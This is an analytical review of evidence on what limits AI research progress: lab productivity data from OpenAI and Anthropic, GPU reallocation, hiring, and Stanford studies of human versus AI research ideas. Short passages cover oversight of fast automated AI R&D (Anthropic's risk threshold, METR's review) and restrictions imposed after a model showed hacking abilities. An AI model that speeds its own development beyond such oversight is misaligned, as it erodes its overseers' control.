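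METR's survey gives an early indication of what has happened since. The median respondent said AI had made them about three times as fast at their tasks. Respondents were also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do with it but matter less. For example, a researcher might have it build an interactive dashboard for some data, which would once have taken much longer but does little for the project.

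Only 71 of the 349 respondents were in the group METR labelled researchers (another 129 were academics and doctoral students), and all the figures are self-reported. METR's own staff, who know how far people misjudge these effects, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. But if slow execution had been the only thing limiting respondents, tripling their speed should have raised the value of their work by more than they reported.

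## What laboratories' own records show about time, compute and hiring

By the spring of 2026, AI agents were writing most of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic, which provides a natural test of the claim that execution is the bottleneck. If coding labour was the main constraint, progress should have sped up about as much as coding did. Otherwise, the labs should have become much busier without getting results much faster. The test is rough because OpenAI's supply of chips was also growing and the agents were getting better at more than coding.

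### A task list for AI research

A lab needs a list of its researchers' tasks before it can record what agents do. Economists usually take such lists from O*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks for computer scientists are too vague for this. In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed a list for AI research alone, which breaks the six phases from "decide" to "communicate" into subcategories and then tasks. The "run" phase, for instance, covers monitoring experiments, maintaining clusters of chips and keeping finished models available to users. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task further whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They gave more detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about those.

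They also rated how far AI already automates each task, from 0 (it adds nothing) to 5 (it does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. They described the ratings as quite subjective.

OpenAI used the list to sort the tokens (fragments of words) that its coding agents produced between January and August 2026. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. Every category then grew, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Token counts can understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence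 of who does the planning.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic graded its own work on the same scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Its AI model, Claude, investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work (grade 4), up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did at least large chunks of more than 90 per cent. It did none of the work fully on its own.

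The index weights tasks by how long they take humans, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A short decision therefore counts for very little, even if it directs months of work. Anthropic also used its own model to judge how much that model contributes.

### What the agents did at OpenAI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, and by October for 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 hours of runtime, spread over several agents at once. These totals include time agents spent on wrong approaches.

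In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, but OpenAI pointed out that its compute had also grown significantly. Extra chips would raise the number of experiments even if nobody coded any faster. The count also doesn't measure how large or informative the experiments were.

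More specific evidence suggests that debugging got easier. Researchers could now ask an agent to explain a crash instead of waiting for a colleague. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours for help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in a main technical-support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions.

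Agents were still unreliable on longer tasks. In November OpenAI published a second set of figures, on tasks that researchers had given agents to finish without help. The Rundown AI reported that the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so some of the gain may come from their learning which tasks to keep for themselves.

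Agents' success varied widely across execution tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. So execution came to need little human effort only in some areas, such as watching a run for signs of trouble, while some of the hardest engineering still needed people.

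The failures also create work. Suppose a researcher gives the agents ten three-hour tasks. At a success rate of 46 per cent, they complete four or five and save about 14 hours. If each of the ten results takes half an hour to check, the researcher spends five of those hours checking. The saving shrinks further if some failures go unnoticed for weeks. In OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to July, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

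OpenAI's mathematics results show how the work of checking can accumulate. In October 2026, the company released a batch of these results from an internal model. The Rundown AI found in the project's revision history that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised fourteen others. It withdrew the three after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A reader can find a sign error in a proof, but exposing a wrong conclusion from a training run may require another training run.

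In interviews, OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. If agents were supplying ideas as well as code by autumn, any speed-up in late 2026 can't be due to faster execution alone.

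### Chips that did not stand idle

OpenAI's September report also describes an unplanned experiment on compute. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, GPU capacity used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Capacity for other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the other classes had been using about three times as much capacity as Astra-class models, and that total capacity fell by only about 2 per cent.

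Researchers who lost access to one model filled nearly all the spare chips within a week, using other experiments that they already had ready or could prepare quickly with agents. If labour had been the limit, more of the chips would have stayed idle. This is the most direct evidence so far that candidate ideas are plentiful and research compute is scarce.

But the figures don't measure how useful the substitute experiments were. A team with spare chips might repeat an old experiment with ten more settings only because the chips are available. OpenAI reported anecdotally that researchers were "finding other uses" for the compute, which could mean either that they had good projects waiting or that they were looking for any way to use it.

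Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and other research, not the final training runs of released models. Mark Chen has likewise said that exploration gets more compute than finished models do. A large budget does not prove a shortage, but this budget and the August episode together suggest that OpenAI could have used even more chips.

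### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

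There is good reason to discount such polls. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own findings that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure, which is that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

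| What Anthropic or METR measured | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff's estimate of their own output | About 4 times | Working without AI |
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The comparison periods differ, so the ratios between the rows are rough. The last figure is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

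Some of the drop from eight to two is probably because the extra code is worth less. METR (2026) suggested that AI may write twice as many lines for the same function, that people may produce large amounts of code they would never have bothered with before, and that researchers may build things because coding with AI is fun. Anthropic described one case of such extra work in which Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April, making one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were valuable, but they probably didn't amount to four years of research progress.

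Some of the drop probably comes from other limits on research, such as compute. If labour were the only constraint, doubling it would double the overall pace, but estimates of the increase needed are all higher than that and differ widely. METR's July note put it at around 3.5 times, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* at around 5, and Anthropic's own earlier estimate at roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing.

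Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. It sells coding agents, so large gains are good publicity. But it also treats fast automated research as a danger and has set an early warning threshold for it. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a caveat that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

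If Anthropic is right about its own work, judgement is now scarcer than execution. One employee said that "humans have ideas" and models then implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. The company said people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and spotting dead ends. It also warned that human review could become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

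Anthropic has tested part of that judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows that the models improved, but not that they now choose better than researchers. It also covers only the next step within a task, not the decision about which project should get a thousand chips, on which feedback arrives much later.

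Anthropic argued that this limit matters less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again. That may be true of improvements to an existing recipe, but the argument is less convincing for the rare changes of recipe that Ilya Sutskever has in mind. Anthropic itself said that getting past a stall might take a new idea on the scale of the transformer.

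### Discoveries outside the labs

In August 2026 METR looked for a similar acceleration in public records of discovery. Reports of software security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those. Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but seven records of algorithmic improvement showed no clear acceleration.

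Two of the seven resemble ordinary machine learning research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, they train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on a single chip, which now takes about two seconds. Execution could hardly be easier, since the runs are short and a single number shows whether a change worked. If execution were the only bottleneck, agents should have transformed both contests.

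METR counted five contributions credited to AI in the nanoGPT contest, and they made up a fairly small share of its overall progress. The researcher Jerry Tworek said people had used a lot of tokens on the contest with "not much coming out of it yet". On CIFAR-10, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the previous record by about 23 per cent, which was not unusually large for that contest.

This is some evidence that good ideas are scarce in these contests, but there are other possible explanations. Both contests have attracted years of effort, so the easy gains may have gone. NanoGPT entrants had also been making regular progress since September 2025, after eight months with little, and METR thought that some of them might have been using AI without saying so. The other five records are less informative about 2026. One, for the commercial solver Gurobi, ends with a 2025 release, and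 another tracks a mathematical bound that people improve by proving theorems rather than running experiments.

Labs may also keep their best algorithms secret. METR noted that Anthropic had limited how much a public Claude model would help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may also have lacked the best tools for that work.

The contrast with security flaws is still suggestive. A large program contains many flaws, a tool can test each suspected one separately, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. In the earlier example's terms, this is like having 20 good ideas among 40, where more tests reliably bring more successes. But part of the contrast may be due to spending, since companies have spent heavily on finding flaws with AI.

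Capability benchmarks don't isolate the effect of easier execution either. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, long before agents wrote most of the labs' code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose linearly by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. That acceleration could reflect both a new idea and the years of engineering that went into OpenAI's reasoning models.

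Later jumps are just as hard to attribute. When Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the trend in 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed several possible explanations, including a fluke, AI speeding up research, and unusually heavy spending on training. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR's evaluators were later confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Better ideas, better choices between them, more chips for experiments and faster coding could all still have contributed. Models also take months to build, so a score in October partly reflects how people worked in spring.

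### Why labs did not simply hire more engineers

Sholto Douglas's argument about Google applies to frontier labs in general. They have billions of dollars and can hire engineers, so if engineering labour were the bottleneck, they would have hired more engineers until something else became the bottleneck. OpenAI had a research staff of only about 500 in late 2025, so something else was presumably already scarcer than engineers.

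One reply is that large teams are hard to coordinate. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Team members who are already busy have to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 among 10 people to 190 among 20. A lab could therefore badly need more engineering work and still slow down if it hired another hundred engineers.

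Another possibility is that the necessary skill is rare. Few people can work out why a training run across thousands of chips has started to go wrong, and they mostly learn how at companies that own that many chips. Most of Google's many thousands of software engineers could not replace them. If this is right, the labour needed for this work is scarce even though there are plenty of engineers.

New staff also need chips. By the estimates Dwarkesh Patel cited, OpenAI spends $10 million to $12 million a year per researcher on experiments. If another 100 researchers shared the same chips, everyone would have a sixth less compute. This explains why labs stay small, but unlike the points about coordination and skill, it supports Douglas's view, because it makes compute the scarcer input.

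Hiring is also weaker evidence about bottlenecks than people making this argument assume. A company that can freely hire staff and buy chips will keep adding each until the last dollar spent on either brings the same return. Depending on prices, it might end up with 500 staff or 5,000, and neither number would show whether doubling staff or doubling chips would add more.

Agents offer a partial test of the replies about coordination and skill, because a lab can add them without recruiting anyone. OpenAI added a great many, and its median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. This much use suggests that researchers had plenty of useful work that nobody had been free to do.

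But OpenAI's survey suggests that the agents' work was worth much less than their hours of runtime imply. In a hypothetical trade, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that was their break-even point and the cut also lasted three months, six people with agents were worth ten without, or about 1.7 people each. That is far below the 5.7 workdays of runtime per researcher, but within the range of 1.4 to 2 times that METR's respondents gave for the increased value of their work.

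### What the pay offers of 2025 bought

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Offers this large suggest that labs were short of something these people had.

They were unlikely to be paying for a longer list of candidate ideas, since OpenAI already had more projects than it could fund. A good idea is worth far more, but it is hard to buy by hiring the researcher who had it. Colleagues can use the idea once the researcher has explained it, and the researcher may never have another as good.

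Selection can justify such pay if the person directs enough compute. Deitke's reported package comes to about $62.5 million a year, several times the cost of the chips a typical OpenAI researcher used. Someone who only made better use of an ordinary share of compute could not earn that back, but someone whose decisions guided $1 billion of experiments could do so by making that spending just over 6 per cent more productive. The same reasoning applies to execution, because an engineer who prevents a failed run on a large cluster also saves a lot of compute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that recruits used to ask how large a team they would lead, but now wanted as few people reporting to them and as many GPUs as possible.

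At the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, Deitke had led work on Molmo, a model that handles both images and text. Leading such a project requires coming up with ideas, choosing which to pursue, and producing a working model, so his record doesn't separate skill with ideas from skill in execution.

Recruits from rival labs also know which approaches their old employer tried and which of them failed. Within the limits of confidentiality agreements, hiring them gives a company some of the results of a competitor's past compute, which could save it months of experiments even if the recruits had no unusual talent. Meta may also have paid to weaken competitors, or to persuade other researchers and investors that it was serious. When a few rich companies bid for the same few dozen people, pay can rise well above what the difference between those people and the next best would justify.

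## Experiments in which people carried out human and AI-generated ideas

Pay and hiring can't show how much of a success came from the idea, because the person who thinks of a research idea usually also carries it out. A group at Stanford University separated the idea from its execution by randomly assigning proposals to researchers who had not written them. In 2024 the group had experts rate human and AI proposals, and in 2025 it published a study of what happened when people carried some of them out.

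### Proposals on paper

For the first stage, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Forty-nine each wrote a proposal, and 79 reviewed proposals without knowing who or what had written them (24 people did both). All the proposals concerned prompting, which means changing the instructions given to an existing model to get better answers. Such projects need little computing power. The writers had ten days, received $300 each and spent 5.5 hours on average.

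The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each of seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics, the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote the human and AI proposals in one style, so that the writing would not reveal which were AI-generated.

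On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in all three of the group's tests. The overall scores were nearly the same, at 4.85 for the AI proposals and 4.68 for the human ones. When Si picked AI proposals from the same pool by hand instead of relying on the system's ranking, their overall score rose to 5.34.

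The human proposals were not the writers' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both put it in the top or the bottom quarter. The halves agreed only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was 71.9 per cent for conference submissions about language models, which include results.

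### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them different

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic remained after the system removed duplicates. It converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and dropped any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8 (identical texts score 1). The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them, but each new batch still contained a smaller share of new ideas than the last, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

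The number of ideas a system generates is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct ideas it has. Another 4,000 would probably have added very few new ones. In the earlier example of forty ideas and ten tests, even a team with perfect judgement would gain nothing from extra ideas that repeat ones it already has. The figure of 200 is rough, because the group chose the threshold by looking at examples and because two proposals can describe the same idea in different words. It also comes from one model with one set of instructions. Several models, or several people, would presumably produce a wider range of ideas.

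The 200 ideas left after the system discarded 95 per cent of its candidates are still far more than most teams could test. In the second study, carrying out one idea took 103 hours on average, so carrying out 200 ideas on a single topic would take one full-time researcher about ten years.

### Forty-three finished projects

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited people to carry out ideas from the first study. They advertised on social media and at conferences, and approached some candidates directly. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. One project stopped because its proposal was so vague that the participant had to invent the method, and the team attributes the other departures to personal reasons. The team paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and covered their computing costs.

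Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen people received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, the models or the methods used for comparison, but not substantially change the proposed method. The group checked every change, and projects based on human ideas and those based on AI ideas both had about three changes on average.

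Some AI proposals were less realistic about the work involved. Six included evaluation by experts or native speakers, and the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Another proposal listed a dataset that doesn't exist. Excluding the six projects barely changed the results.

Another 58 researchers then reviewed the finished papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project had four or five reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. An overall score of 3 meant clear rejection at a major AI conference, and 6 meant just above the acceptance threshold. For effectiveness, 3 meant the method was mostly no better than existing ones, 5 meant mixed results, and 8 meant strong, consistent improvements.

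| Average score | AI proposals | AI projects | Change | Human proposals | Human projects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | -1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | -0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | -1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | -1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | -0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | -1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | -0.63 |

The drop in an idea's score after it is carried out, called the ideation-execution gap, was significantly larger for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures. The completed human projects also scored higher on all four, but none of those differences was statistically significant when each project counted once. When each review counted separately, the human lead was significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. That test is less trustworthy because reviews of the same project aren't independent.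 The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they ended up worse.

Part of the gap may be due to chance in which ideas were selected. The 24 AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.0 as proposals, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the full first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 in the first study. The selection seems to have included more AI proposals with generous reviewers and more human proposals with harsh ones, and scores tend to move back towards the average when other people judge the same idea. Effectiveness falls by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones when measured from the first study's averages, which reduces the difference between the two drops from 1.8 points to a still considerable 1.1.

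### How one plausible proposal failed

One AI proposal, "Differential Confidence Mapping", addressed language models' tendency to express high confidence in wrong answers. The researcher would take many questions, write easier and harder variants of each, and ask the model which variant it was more confident of answering correctly. These comparisons would form a map of the model's confidence across subjects. For a new question, the method would find the nearest part of the map and use it to adjust the model's stated confidence. Reviewers gave the proposal 6 for novelty, 6 for excitement and 5.3 overall, which was better than the average human proposal.

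The participant built the map for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and compared it with two much simpler methods. The first is to fit a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The second is to ask the model the same question several times and use the level of agreement among its answers as the confidence.

The simple curve, a standard method, left an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 0.4 percentage points, so there was little error left for the proposal to reduce, at least on these questions. The map's gap was 0.6 points at its best setting. The map did better on one measure, which is how accurate a model is when it can skip the questions it is least sure about. It scored 0.8, against 0.7 for repeated asking and 0.5 for the curve, but a small change to one setting cut its score to 0.6. Reviewers of the finished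 project raised its novelty score slightly, to 6.3, and gave it 2.3 both for effectiveness and overall.

The idea may not be the only reason for the poor result. The proposal only sketched how to "develop a method" for using the map, so the participant had to choose a formula. The formula subtracts a correction from the stated confidence, and the correction shrinks extremely fast as a question gets further from the nearest point on the map. At the best setting, a distance of 0.01 (where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated) reduces the correction to about 0.00002. For many questions, the map may therefore have changed almost nothing, so that most of the adjustment came from a final step that fits the same kind of curve as the simple method. A different formula might have done better, although there was very little error left to remove. One of the researchers interviewed in 2024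 had worried about this ambiguity when AI agents carry out ideas, and it also arises when people do.

This project had the lowest overall score of the eight that Si and colleagues drew at random and printed in full. The other four AI projects among the eight scored between 4.0 and 5.0.

### Good ideas and mediocre ones

Because the group assigned ideas at random, differences in skill between the executors should even out on average, but in a sample this small they didn't even out completely. The people who received AI ideas knew their topics slightly better (3.4 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale) but spent less time on them (94 hours versus 113). Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups, and the projects about equally faithful to the proposals. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the AI ideas had weaknesses that didn't show in their proposals.

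The reviewers' comments show why weaknesses are hard to spot in a proposal. Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed the experiments would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of finished projects could see when a method did not beat a basic prompt, cost too much to run or had not been compared with strong competing methods.

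These results suggest that candidate ideas are plentiful but good ones are not. The average project scored well below the acceptance threshold of 6, whether the idea came from a person or an AI. But the scores don't measure how often a working research team's ideas succeed. The human writers submitted ordinary ideas, mostly thought up for the study, while a team would normally choose among its ideas before spending 100 hours on one.

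A team would also change an idea that was failing. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. They traced eight projects and found that the decisive change in each followed a specific result or paper. The Stanford rule against changing the method made the comparison fair, but it removed the stage at which researchers often turn a weak idea into a good one. If Li and Chen are right, researchers find some good ideas only by carrying out worse ones. Their eight cases can't show how common this is, because they chose projects whose authors had explained each step.

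The study also included only 43 projects, so a few unusually able or careless executors could have shifted the averages. Automated executors now make much larger samples possible. The projects were on prompting, which takes few resources to study and which many people work on, so many obvious improvements may already have been found. Good ideas could be more common in less explored areas. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old, and newer models may propose better ones.

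In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to improve small machine learning programs for eight tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Ideas from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 raised the score 88 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52 per cent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. But the starting programs ranked near the middle of the contest leaderboards, which left room for well-known improvements, and the group ran each idea only once. Beating a mediocre program is also much easier than producing a publishable result. Still, good ideas for improving such programs are plentiful, at least from the best of the three models.

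*TasteVal*, the test of research judgement mentioned earlier, used an AI model to label 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how much they departed from published work. The model found none with a major component that was missing from the literature. The human experts who attempted the same tasks did no better by this standard. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent altered a known component. Both groups were limited to 40 hours on one chip, which gave them little reason to risk trying something new. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion that tweaks are abundant but new recipes are rare.

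### Picking the better idea before anyone tests it

In the second Stanford study, a proposal's overall score barely predicted the finished project's score. The correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and -0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Among AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting (-0.32). With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, all three correlations are compatible with no relationship or a modest positive one.

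Choosing between two ideas should be easier than scoring one on its own. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two methods compared in the same conference paper had done better on more benchmarks, without seeing the results. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. It then predicted correctly for 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs.

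To compare the AI system with people, Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers, five for each topic, who spent about nine minutes on each answer. The researchers' majority vote was right for 22 pairs, slightly worse than guessing, while the AI system was right for 29. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human total to 27, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their answers to the same pairs, which inflates the total. Experts might also do better with more time, or with ideas from their own projects. Even so, their poor results are consistent with the weak correlations in the Stanford study, and with the view of some interviewed researchers that validation is the hard part of ideation.

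Later studies tried similar tests. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) used models without special training to compare pairs of complete machine learning solutions. Bansal and colleagues asked whether a single change would raise or lower a program's score.

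| Test | Best AI accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: 1,585 pairs from papers | 77% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without training on pairs |
| Wen and colleagues: 45 language-processing pairs | 64% | 49% for experts' majority vote, 60% for the best experts |
| Wen and colleagues: 33 pairs from the Stanford projects | 64% | 50% for guessing |
| Mule and colleagues: 869 pairs from leaderboards | 77% | 61% for GPT-5 |
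| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*: 18,438 pairs of solutions | 61.5% | 50.8% for always choosing the more complex one |
| Bansal and colleagues: 269 changes to small programs | 82% | 69% for the weakest model |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Wen and colleagues, like Mule and colleagues, asked each question twice with the ideas in opposite order, and counted the answer as wrong if the choice changed. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent, not 50. GPT-4.1's 52 per cent before training may reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe such models as no better than guessing.

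Models may also be less useful to a working team than their high scores on published ideas suggest. Researchers rarely publish a method that loses every comparison, and the published description of a winning method usually includes the revisions that made it win. Wen and colleagues found little sign that their system relied on clues such as an idea's age or length, but they could not rule out other shortcuts. Accuracy also fell on less familiar material. The model that Mule and colleagues trained dropped from 77 to 46 per cent on newer pairs from outside language processing, about the same as GPT-5.

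The 33 pairs from the Stanford projects avoid some of these problems because nobody had published the ideas. In each pair, the system had to choose between a new idea and the existing method it was meant to beat. It chose correctly in 21 pairs, but random guessing would get at least that many right about one time in twelve. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the existing method might have done better.

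### How much a prediction is worth

Even moderately accurate predictions could save experiments. A team with 100 pairs of ideas and enough resources to test one from each pair would choose the better idea 50 times by guessing and 64 times with 64 per cent accuracy. Making those predictions takes very little work compared with running another 14 projects of 100 hours each. But the better idea in a pair may still be worse than what the team already has, and a team with hundreds of candidates needs to know which few are worth testing.

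Bansal and colleagues came closer to that problem by asking models to predict how much each proposed change would raise or lower performance. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the real outcomes. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the idea such a model ranks first has, on average, 70 per cent of the best idea's advantage over the average idea (the square root of 0.49 is 0.7). All five models underestimated large effects, and accuracy varied greatly between tasks. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that was supposed to make a dog-breed classifier worse, and Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in performance, but the change produced a large gain.

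The group had asked for harmful ideas in half the cases to get a wide range of outcomes. A real team chooses among ideas that are all supposed to help, and those are probably harder to tell apart.

The same study also checked, on a small scale, how much the executor matters. Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas had nearly the same effect no matter which of the two implemented them. When an idea is a precise instruction for a short program, competent executors get almost the same result, so the choice of idea determines the outcome. Vaguer ideas, such as the confidence map, left more to the executor.

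*TasteVal* suggests that good predictions are only part of choosing experiments well. Its best model, again Opus 5.5, matched the strongest human attempts with 2.3 times the compute efficiency (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). But when models predicted the score of the next experiment, they closed only about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. The strongest human experts gained a different advantage by first measuring how much results varied between identical runs and then ignoring any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

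The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When *TasteVal* withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

Experts who judge ideas from written proposals seem to choose about as well as the random team in the example of forty ideas and ten tests. For them, "execution is everything" is reasonable advice even though most of their ideas are bad. Researchers who can try an idea with little effort before committing to it probably choose better. If models can predict the results of large training runs as well as they predict those of 15-minute Kaggle programs, labs could discard many bad ideas without testing them, and a shortage of good ideas would start to matter more.

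## Experiments in which machines carry out ideas in bulk

People spent about 4,400 hours on the 43 projects in the second Stanford study. An automated executor can test more than 43 ideas in a single batch. Researchers have begun using these systems to see whether results keep improving as machines test more ideas, or stall because something else is missing.

### How much execution AI can supply

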